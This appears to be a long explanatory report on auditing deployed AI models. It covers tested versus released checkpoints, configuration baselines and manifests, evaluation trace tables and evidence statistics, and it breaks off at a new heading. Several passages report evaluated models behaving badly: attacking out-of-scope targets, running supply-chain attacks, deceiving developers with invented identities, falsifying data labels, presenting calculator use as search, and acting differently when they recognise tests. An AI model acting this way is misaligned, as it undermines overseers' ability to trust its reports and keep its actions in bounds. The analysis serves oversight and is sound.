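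Outside testers still often receive an earlier version of a model than the one released. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles public statements about their access. The blogger used an AI model for the research and checked only some entries by hand, so the details should be treated with caution. According to this list, METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days. The UK's AI Security Institute got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch in September 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment before the launch on 5 February because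 it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. When testing periods are this short, a developer that keeps training until the last week can hardly give outside testers the final model.

The dates of the named incidents are not evidence that the problem has gone away. In a study published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall could not measure changes to weights, system prompts or routing because outsiders cannot observe them. They also found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the model being served is the one described in its safety documents. Every case above became public because the difference was large enough to notice or because somebody disclosed it.

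### Which audit would have caught each case?

If each company had kept an approved record of what it intended to serve, the physical audit (PCA) would have checked the running service against it. The functional audit (FCA) would have checked the company's claims against its test results, and checked which version produced those results.

| Case | PCA | FCA | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | No | Yes | The risk tests used an earlier checkpoint than the release |
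| o3 | No | Yes | The December scores came from another model with more computing |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | Yes | The rating belonged to another fine-tune |
| GPT-4o update | No | Probably not | OpenAI tested the update and released it, but the tests missed the fault |
| Grok system prompt | Yes, if done after the edit | No | The live prompt departed from the approved one |
| deepseek-chat | Yes, if the customer's record names the exact version | Only if repeated | The name stayed the same while the model changed |
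| Claude serving bugs | Partly | No | Two bugs involved routing or settings, and one lay in the compiler |

A PCA would have missed the first three, even though they are the clearest examples of a company testing one thing and releasing another. OpenAI meant to release o1-dec5-release, Meta meant to release the Maverick weights that people downloaded, and both products presumably matched their own documentation. The error was in the test evidence, and auditors find it only if they ask which version produced each score. An FCA team that only compared o1's hacking results with the limit for "low" risk would have passed it, and passing would have been easier because the older checkpoint was weaker.

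An audit of Grok on launch day would have found the approved prompt in place, so xAI would have needed a continuous check, such as comparing a hash of the live prompt (a short value computed from the text, which changes if anyone edits it) with the hash of the approved one. A similar check might have exposed Claude's misconfigured servers if the approved record covered server settings and request routing as well as weights.

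The GPT-4o update would probably have passed both audits, because OpenAI released what it had tested and had no stated requirement about flattery. A strict audit team might still have recorded the testers' unease as a finding and required a written response before release. The audits would have had no similar chance to catch the compiler bug, because every file and setting could have matched the record while the chips produced the wrong output. Anthropic could have caught it only by repeatedly testing the live service with more sensitive tests than it had.

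## What exactly would have to be audited in an AI release?

Before either audit can start, someone has to decide which parts of the release are configuration items. An auditor who compared only weight files would have missed the compiler fault that degraded Claude's answers in 2025, but requiring a record of every piece of software that handles a request would be unreasonable.

### The parts of a deployed model

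Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to a deployed model into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights, for example through further training or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time). System-layer changes alter what surrounds the weights, such as the system prompt, classifiers or tools. Surface-layer changes are differences between the places where people use the model, such as a chatbot and an API, and include swapping models mid-session. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, although many changes after release happen in the system layer.

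The table below follows this division. Abraham and Bucknall do not assign a layer to serving software, hardware, sampling settings, agent harnesses, access tiers or usage policies, so where to place these items is a matter of judgement.

| Layer | Item | What a change can do | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights | Alter any ability or refusal | Hash of each file |
| Model | Numerical precision | Shift answers while the model's name stays the same | Name of the number format, hash of the converted file |
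| System | Tokenizer | Give the model different numbers for the same text | Hash |
| System | Serving software and hardware | Corrupt the choice of the next piece of text | Build and compiler versions, chip type |
| System | Sampling settings | Make answers more or less varied | The values themselves |
| System | Reasoning budget | Raise or lower scores on hard problems | Effort setting, token limit |
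| System | System prompt | Change refusals, tone and subject matter | Full text and its hash |
| System | Classifiers | Block or admit whole categories of request | Hash, blocking threshold |
| System | Routing | Send a request to a different model | Version of the rules, list of destination models |
| System | Retrieval | Put new facts or hostile instructions in front of the model | Index version, list of sources |
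| System | Tools | Let the model act, for instance by running code | List of tools, versions and permissions |
| System | Agent harness | Change what the model remembers between steps | Code version and settings |
| Surface | Access tier | Give some users weaker safeguards | Name and rules of the tier |
| Surface | Usage policy | Change what counts as a harmful answer | Dated text |

The tokenizer splits text into words or parts of words, called tokens, and gives each one a number. A model only works properly with the tokenizer it was trained with. Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and a fixed seed makes the random choices repeatable. Abraham and Bucknall warn that these controls only reduce variation within one snapshot and do not guarantee that the same snapshot will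 still be in service next month. A test record therefore needs both the settings and the snapshot's identifier.

Numerical precision is easy to lose track of because the company running a model may not be the one that made it. Abraham and Bucknall found that two hosting companies, Together AI and Groq, served the same weights of OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI used a number format called MXFP4, while Groq did not disclose its precision. Of the seven hosts they examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used. They also found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same OpenAI model can behave differently on the two services.

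The usage policy is in the table because it determines how testers score the results, even though it is a legal text that the model may never receive. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack the cyber safeguards of one of its models, reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was work its policy allows, and that in the other ten the testers had split an attack into separate requests that the policy also allows. Under a stricter policy, the same transcripts could have counted as failures. None of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied ties a version of its content policy to a particular model version, so two scores a year apart may be based on different rules.

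### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same semi-private games. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other.

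With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built.

The effect of the reasoning budget depended on the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. An engineer who saw only the Provider Adapter results might have classed reasoning effort as a minor item. It is therefore risky to decide which parts matter by testing them one at a time.

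OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but it also said that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, use both settings. If so, a test of dangerous abilities on a harness without them could badly understate what users can get from the model.

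Readers who saw only the scores compared results from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and reports that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large gain.

### One model, two names

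On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with identical weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company did the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to hacking. The probe's verdict and a separate language model's judgment then determine whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers flagged requests instead.

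Anthropic published no separate cyber results for Fable 5.1. It argued that Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8, its fallback model, on cyber tasks because the classifiers fired consistently in all its cyber capability tests. The evidence for Fable's safety therefore includes Opus 4.8. If Anthropic replaced the fallback with a stronger model or loosened the classifiers, the safety argument would no longer hold, even though the hash of Fable's weights would stay the same. Fable's baseline therefore has to include Opus 4.8.

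An audit would also have to cover the system prompt. Anthropic measured how often the model gave harmless answers to harmful requests. The rate was 94.67% through the API without a system prompt and 99.53% on the claude.ai website with a near-final version of the production prompt, so harmful answers were about eleven times as common without the prompt. The model did worse than Anthropic's previous one mostly because of questions about illegal drugs, and Anthropic says it graded strictly. Both tests left out some of the safeguards that run in production. Still, a business that builds on the API and writes its own prompt can't rely on the website's figure, and an auditor would want to know what changed between the near-final prompt and the final one.

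The names Fable and Mythos do not identify which configuration a user has. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one passage, but in another says that Mythos relaxes certain safeguards, with biology first and cyber to follow. Direct access to Mythos 5.1 is restricted, yet the model also runs Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. Anthropic states which configuration it tested in each part of the card, but an auditor would still need separate manifests for Fable on the website, Fable through the API, Mythos for life scientists and Claude Security.

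### Where to draw the boundary

If the baseline covered only the weights, Astra's two results would count as coming from one configuration, and Fable and Mythos would also count as one configuration. A baseline that covered everything would be impractical. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) list the traces that each stage of an AI system's life leaves for criminal investigators, but they give no full list for the stage at which engineers build the model into a product, because those components are as varied as software. Even with a complete list, a developer would have to open a change record for every security patch to a web server, and reviewers would soon stop reading the records.

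A workable rule is to include an item in the baseline if someone could change it without changing any other listed item, and if that change could plausibly alter a result the safety claim depends on. Fable's fallback model and Astra's harness meet both conditions. The web page's colour scheme does not meet the second. The version of one software library does not meet the first if the manifest already has a hash for the whole serving build, since changing the library would change the hash.

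It is hard to judge what "plausibly" covers. Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI's own staff until they looked at the harness, so developers will sometimes leave out an item that turns out to matter. The best protection is probably to record much more than anyone has to approve. Saving a compiler's version takes almost no effort, while having a committee approve each new version takes a good deal. A developer could record the compiler version automatically and control it formally only if tests, or an incident like Claude's, gave a reason.

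How finely to divide the items is a separate choice. One hash for the entire serving build is simple to check, but it changes with every trivial patch and doesn't show what changed. Separate hashes for the tokenizer, the harness and the classifiers make a longer list but show which of them changed.

### Two proposals for keeping the record

Most work on this problem concerns agents, applications in which models use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) adapts the older discipline of configuration management to agents. In ACM, every prompt, tool, model, workflow and policy is a configuration item. Editing an item creates a new revision with its own identifier and hash, and the old revision stays on file. A release baseline lists exact revisions, so it can never refer to "the current prompt".

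ACM holds this information in four linked graphs, or maps of items and their connections:

- The configuration graph contains the items and what depends on what.
- The evolution graph tracks which revision replaced which.
- The assurance graph holds the policies and the evidence.
- The runtime graph contains what happened when the system ran, with links back to the revisions involved.

Runtime events cannot change the approved configuration. In a case like Claude's compiler fault, the configuration graph might look normal, and the fault would appear only in the runtime graph, if someone had logged it.

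The dependencies let ACM trace the effects of a change. If a developer edits a prompt, the software marks the prompt as directly affected, then marks the agent that uses it and the workflow that contains the agent. Each marked item must be reassessed before anyone trusts it again. Depending on the type of connection, a mark can lead to a block on use or serve only as a warning. Quessadda-Vial leaves each organisation to decide what evidence is enough, so ACM can show a developer which items to reassess but not whether to retest them. The evidence for ACM is limited to a working implementation and trials with three agent frameworks, which show that one scheme can represent all three. Nobody has yet shown that it prevents mismatches in a company's live service.

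In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian proposed a log of events. Each entry has a time, the person or system responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. It also includes a hash that ties it to the previous entry, so that later tampering can be detected. For a deployment, the log would record the approved model version, the prompt templates, the sampling settings, the retrieval and tool configuration, the safety filters, and who can change the system or roll it back. The log would also record human decisions: approvals, formal statements such as confirmation that an evaluation was complete, and waivers, which correspond to deviations in defense.

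If a bank's chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage, investigators could use such a log to find out which model and prompt were live that day and who had approved them, without searching through old emails. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the log only establishes the order of events, and people still have to work out the cause.

The two proposals differ on how much to include. ACM's principles require developers to represent every artifact that influences the system's behaviour. Ojewale and colleagues would preserve only enough to tell when a change in configuration might explain a change in results, not "every low-level knob". Their rule is more realistic for a large developer, but it suits investigations after an incident better than approval before a release. The approaches are complementary, since ACM covers identification and baselines while their audit trail covers status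 accounting.

### Models that keep learning

Everything so far assumes that the weights stay fixed between releases, but in continual learning a model would update its weights while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns each time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from those the evaluators tested, although nobody has decided to release a new version.

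In one of its scenarios, users push back when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that refusing is usually a mistake and gradually refuses less, even though nobody is attacking it. Retrieval and chat memory are easier to handle because the weights stay the same and an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody can reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights. Continuous testing might not solve this either, since the model could learn from the tests how to pass them.

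The Oxford group suggests limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, logs of what it learned, continuous certification, and designs that keep safety behaviour in a part that doesn't learn. The last would suit a configuration audit best, because auditors could check the fixed part against a hash. But currently, what makes a model refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned.

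Another option would be to baseline the learning process: the starting weights, the update method, the filters on incoming data, and the schedule for saving and testing snapshots. Engineers do something similar for a pump seal, which wears from the first day, by setting a wear limit and an inspection interval. They can do this because they know roughly how much wear leads to a leak. Nobody could yet set such a limit for changes in weights. The problem is not yet urgent, since the Oxford group thought in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models.

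### A sample manifest

For a model with fixed weights, a manifest can fit on a page. This one describes an invented model, Heron 2, as deployed in the company's public chatbot. The hashes are shortened, and the last row lists what the developer chose to leave out, so that an auditor can dispute those omissions.

| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Heron 2, public chatbot, standard tier, 1 October 2026 |
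| Weights | heron-2-0918, hash 7c41…e09b |
| Precision | FP8, converted file hash 19fa…3d52 |
| Tokenizer | Version 5, hash b2d0…71ac |
| Serving software and hardware | Build 418, hash 90e3…c6f1, compiler 6.2, two approved chip types |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, no fixed seed |
| Reasoning budget | Medium effort, at most 32,000 tokens |
| System prompt | Revision 12, hash 5be8…04d7, full text on file |
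| Classifiers | Cyber version 9, hash a13c…88e2, threshold 0.70; biology version 6, hash f407…2b9d, threshold 0.55 |
| Routing | Rule set 7; flagged requests go to heron-1-0302, hash 63d9…a518 |
| Retrieval | Live web search, so no fixed index; blocked-site list version 31 |
| Tools | Web search version 4; code execution version 2, without network access |
| Agent harness | Version 3.2, hash d85a…17ce; keeps reasoning, compacts above 150,000 tokens |
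| Usage policy | Text dated 1 August 2026 |
| Left out | Web page design, billing, load balancing between identical servers |

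## How could an auditor check that test results support the released model?

In a defense functional configuration audit (FCA), auditors compare test records with an agreed specification. An AI model has no such specification, but two of the developer's documents are close substitutes. The safety framework states in advance how the developer will respond to dangerous abilities, and the system card contains the developer's claims about a particular model.

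### What stands in for the specification

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes the frameworks of two developers, including OpenAI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets High and Critical thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

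Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold under these rules takes judgement, because OpenAI weighs the test results alongside all its other evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, citing both evaluations and expert assessments. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. An auditor can check such a decision only if the developer has recorded what evidence it used.

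Once OpenAI accepted that Astra had the dangerous ability, the case for release depended on its safeguards and the model's behavior, and the tests had to support that case. The configuration of the classifiers therefore matters as much as the weights.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is looser. According to Samadi, the company acknowledges it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. Instead, it commits to publishing arguments that make a strong case for safety. An auditor would have to break such an argument into separate claims before checking them.

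### A trace table for GPT-6 Astra

The matrix in a defense functional configuration audit (FCA) links each requirement to a method and a result. For an AI model, it also needs a column for the configuration tested, because the released model can differ from the one tested. For example, o1's risk ratings came from an earlier checkpoint than the one released. The claims and results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column lists the issues an auditor would raise.

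| Claim | Evaluation | Configuration tested | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra resists prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in content it reads) better than Sol | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a security testing company | A "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | Estimated 8.5% success within 15 attempts; Sol 27.0% | Is this the released checkpoint, with the released safeguards? |
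| Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol | Very hard hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby | No cyber safeguards, maximum reasoning effort | Astra never attacked the shortcut; Sol did in 55.4% of cases | Covers only two planted services |
| Same claim | Simulated hacking tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Pre-release Astra | Out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access | Seems to conflict with the row above |
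| Astra rarely deceives or sabotages | Apollo Research's simulated research task | A "near-final, representative version" | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs; Sol 36 of 100 | What changed before release? |
| Astra misbehaves less in coding work | 54,218 replayed tasks from OpenAI staff | Production harness and system prompt | 34 serious flags; Sol 73 | Customers may use it differently |
| Astra gives better health answers than Sol | HealthBench Professional | Set-up corrected on 22 September | 64.7 points; Sol 60.5 | Did anyone rely on the earlier figures? |

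The most important finding would come from the second and third rows. In OpenAI's test, Astra stayed within its limits better than Sol, but AISI found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often. Both results can be correct because the tasks differ. But OpenAI's general claim that Astra is better at staying within scope is broader than the evidence supports, so an FCA team would ask the company to narrow the claim or explain the conflict.

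The health row shows that auditors need to check the test's configuration as well as the model's. OpenAI found that it had misconfigured the evaluation. It followed good status accounting by publishing corrected figures 19 days after release and recording the correction in the card's change log.

### What developers report about their tests

Outsiders can fill in such a table only if developers publish enough detail. STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state the exact model version tested and the safeguards active at the time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one report, but no report met any of the other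 seven.

Individual evaluations scored much lower. The best-documented one in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. No report fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. Unless a report specifies that result, an FCA team can't say whether a test passed.

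Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report was probably worse. The reports are also more than a year old. Even a perfect score would only show that the developer had described its tests well, since STREAM does not check whether the tested version is the released one.

### When can evidence from an earlier checkpoint count?

It is safest to repeat every evaluation on the exact release candidate. Automated tests need little more than computing time, so a developer rarely has a good reason to skip them. Human red teaming and outside testing take longer, and the developer may keep training in the meantime. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra, with high-volume access on only two. Some evidence will therefore come from an earlier checkpoint, and the auditor has to decide whether it still applies.

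Whether an earlier checkpoint's test results apply to the released model depends partly on the claim. If the checkpoint managed a dangerous task, it is prudent to assume that the released model can too. If the checkpoint failed, that is weaker evidence that the released model would fail, because later training may have supplied the missing skill. Results about refusals are probably the riskiest to carry over, since fine-tuning shapes refusals and developers often continue fine-tuning until shortly before release.

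Whether test results support the released model also depends on what changed between the tested and released checkpoints. A developer's reason for further training, such as the better instruction-following that OpenAI cited for o1, is weak evidence of what the training did, so the auditor needs measurements from both checkpoints.

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests to a checkpoint and 20 succeed, meaning that the model gives the help requested. After two more weeks of training, it sends 1,000 requests to the release candidate and 32 succeed. The success rate has risen from 2.0% to 3.2%, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Both rates come from samples, so the true difference is uncertain. Its standard error is

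√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 + 0.032 × 0.968 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0071,

or 0.71 points. The 95% interval is 1.2 ± 1.96 × 0.71, which runs from about −0.2 to 2.6 points.

The interval includes zero, so the developer can truthfully report that the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the checkpoints are equivalent, because the test could not rule out a rise of 2.6 points, which would more than double the original rate.

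This way of arguing also favours weak tests. If the developer had sent only 100 requests to each checkpoint, with two successes on the first and three on the second, the interval for the difference would run from about −3.3 to 5.3 points. Almost any change would then pass as insignificant. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that one regression from Sol, on hateful content in image tests, "is not statistically significant". The regression may be harmless, but a reader can't tell from that phrase alone how large a regression the test could have missed.

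To show equivalence, the developer has to choose a margin before testing, such as one point, and reuse the old evidence only if the whole interval lies within that margin. Where only a rise matters, as with harmful answers, only the upper end of the interval has to be below the margin. In the example, the upper end is 2.6 points, so the old evidence can't be reused. If both checkpoints truly failed on 2% of requests, the developer would need about 3,100 requests per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of showing that any rise was under one point.

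The margin should come from the safety claim. Suppose the developer had promised a success rate below 4%. The 95% interval for the earlier checkpoint's rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%, which supports the promise. The release candidate's interval is about 2.3% to 4.5%, which doesn't. If the developer cited "no significant difference" to apply the earlier checkpoint's pass to the release candidate, it would be making a claim that the release candidate's own results don't support.

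Auditors should also ask for the result of each request, not only the totals. Suppose the developer sent the same 1,000 requests to both checkpoints, and the release candidate complied with the original 20 and 12 more. Every change was then for the worse, and the interval calculated from the paired results is about 0.5 to 1.9 points, which excludes zero. If the two checkpoints had complied with entirely different requests, the interval would again be about −0.2 to 2.6. Models also vary from one run to the next, so the developer should run the earlier checkpoint twice to see how many results change by chance.

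A large sample doesn't help if the test is too easy. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. On a harder version that required every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. An auditor who had only the easier version might have wrongly concluded that the two models were equally capable.

For resource-intensive evaluations, a developer could run a less intensive automated test on both checkpoints and carry over the original evaluation result if the test shows equivalence. This works only if the automated test responds to the same changes as the full evaluation, which the developer would have to show on earlier models. The developer can also replay old attacks on the new checkpoint, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But replays may give false confidence. Samadi cites a Google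 DeepMind report that reached this conclusion about attacks not adapted to the defence being tested. Small losses within the equivalence margin can also add up over many updates, so one comparison is not enough for a model that changes often.

### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that a developer should test a model both before and after adding safeguards. A test without safeguards estimates the harm someone could do by getting around them, for instance by jailbreaking the model, fine-tuning it or stealing its weights. A test with safeguards shows how well they work. Neither result can replace the other.

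| Dangerous ability without safeguards? | Refuses reliably with safeguards? | What follows, according to Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights |
| No | No | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards for stronger models |
| Yes | Yes | May be safe through an API, but not as downloadable weights |
| Yes | No | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

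A developer that reports only that its model reliably refuses could be in the first row or the third, and the two cases call for different decisions about who gets access and how carefully to protect the weights. Bowen and colleagues found in their review that companies rarely reported both kinds of result and that outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers switched off and published its findings on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Also in simulation, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and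 used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

These figures indicate what the model may attempt if the classifiers fail or are absent. To estimate how often it would succeed in the released product, where OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks, the auditor would need results from the same tasks with the classifiers on. AISI made a similar distinction in a statement about earlier cyber tests, quoted by Mobile Europe. It said that it disables classifiers to measure a model's maximum capability, and that the configurations it tested are not commercially available.

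Switching off the classifiers does not give a fully unprotected model in Bowen and colleagues' sense, because any refusal training remains in the weights. The trace table should therefore list each safeguard separately.

It should also record what each percentage measures. The 29.2% is well over twice the system card's rate of 12% (60 of 499 runs). The two figures may cover different tasks, definitions of an attack or versions of the model, and an auditor would have to find out which.

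The Astra card also reports results from the same tests with and without one safeguard, OpenAI's confirmation policy, which contains instructions on when its agents should ask the user before acting. In simulated office work, the policy cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Dropping the policy would badly weaken Sol's safety claim but hardly affect Astra's. Tests run only with the policy on would not have shown this difference.

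Some departures are in the test environment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results AISI published in December 2026, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled, took over a simulated company network in every completed run. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and no human defenders were watching. AISI disclosed all of this, and an FCA team would put it in the table beside the result, since all three conditions could have made the attack easier.

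### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it is being tested, even if the released version has the same weights, prompts and safeguards. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings that resemble ordinary use. Suppose a developer promises that a model will scheme in fewer than 10% of runs, and it schemes in 5% of test runs but 25% of runs in ordinary use. The differential is −20 percentage points, and the test results appear to support the promise even though the released model breaks it.

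To check whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, an auditor needs separate results for each setting. Repeating the test doesn't reveal a difference, and Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score across test and realistic tasks can't identify one either. In their example, one model misbehaves in every test and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. An evaluator who averages equal numbers of each kind of task gets a 50% misbehavior rate for both models.

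There is good evidence that some models recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found internal signs of a model recognising it was being tested on 26% of problems in one coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. They also cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

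A model may behave better when it expects a grader, or worse when it concludes that its environment isn't real. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2% figure would overstate the danger in real use. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

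Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure called TRACE. The auditor writes down the exact claim, runs the same tasks on the same model version in test-like and realistic settings, and then removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour. This yields a narrower claim, such as "the scheming rate was low under test conditions". If nobody can construct a realistic version of the task, the claim about deployment stays undetermined. So far, they have applied TRACE only retrospectively, to published incidents, and developers could tune a model to the known cues. Still, TRACE fits an FCA well because the auditor can use it to determine how far a result supports a claim.

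### Testing on replayed conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation makes tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the predictions they had made from the simulated replies. They used about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

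The models could barely distinguish the simulated conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and about 99% or more of the traditional evaluations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases where a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. The simulation's predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or 6.7.

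But for GPT-5.4, the only release where the researchers fixed their forecasts before they saw the outcomes, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behaviour called "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, probably because they had generated the replies on different software from the production system. Their evidence comes from simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where any gap between the simulated and real rates must come mainly from the set-up. An auditor could ask for the same check on any evaluation presented as representative of the product.

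The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which excludes many of the catastrophic cases that safety frameworks cover. Outsiders also lack access to OpenAI's conversations. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. An outside auditor could still notice a large discrepancy at that level of accuracy.

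### What if nobody can write a complete specification?

A sceptic could object that this exercise assumes a list of requirements that nobody can write. A pump has a handful of functions, but people use a chatbot for almost anything, so no list covers every way it could go wrong. Even a written requirement may have no test. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, its guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already prohibited flattering users, but none of its release evaluations measured flattery.

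One reply is that an FCA can be useful without a complete specification. Developers already make specific claims to justify a release, and an auditor can check whether each is supported. In the Astra example, the auditor would find a conflict about scope, an unexplained "near-final" version and two different attack rates.

Engineering specifications are incomplete too. On Apollo 13, nobody had required a test of the tank's switches under load. Engineers add requirements when they learn of new faults, and AI developers can do the same. OpenAI built the test with the planted shortcut after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Replaying conversations could help developers find faults earlier. Williams and colleagues report that their automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, though the finding is retrospective and covers one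 fairly common behaviour.

These replies justify the audit but don't fully answer the objection. Engineers can usually predict from physics which kinds of fault a pump might have, whereas a newly trained model may misbehave in a way that no earlier model has. Help Net Security reports that AISI calls finding such novel failures "an urgent and open technical question". A developer that writes its own requirements also has an incentive to make them easy to meet. An FCA can show that the evidence supports the developer's claims, but someone other than the developer needs to review the choice of claims separately.

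## How can anyone show that the evaluated files are the files being served?

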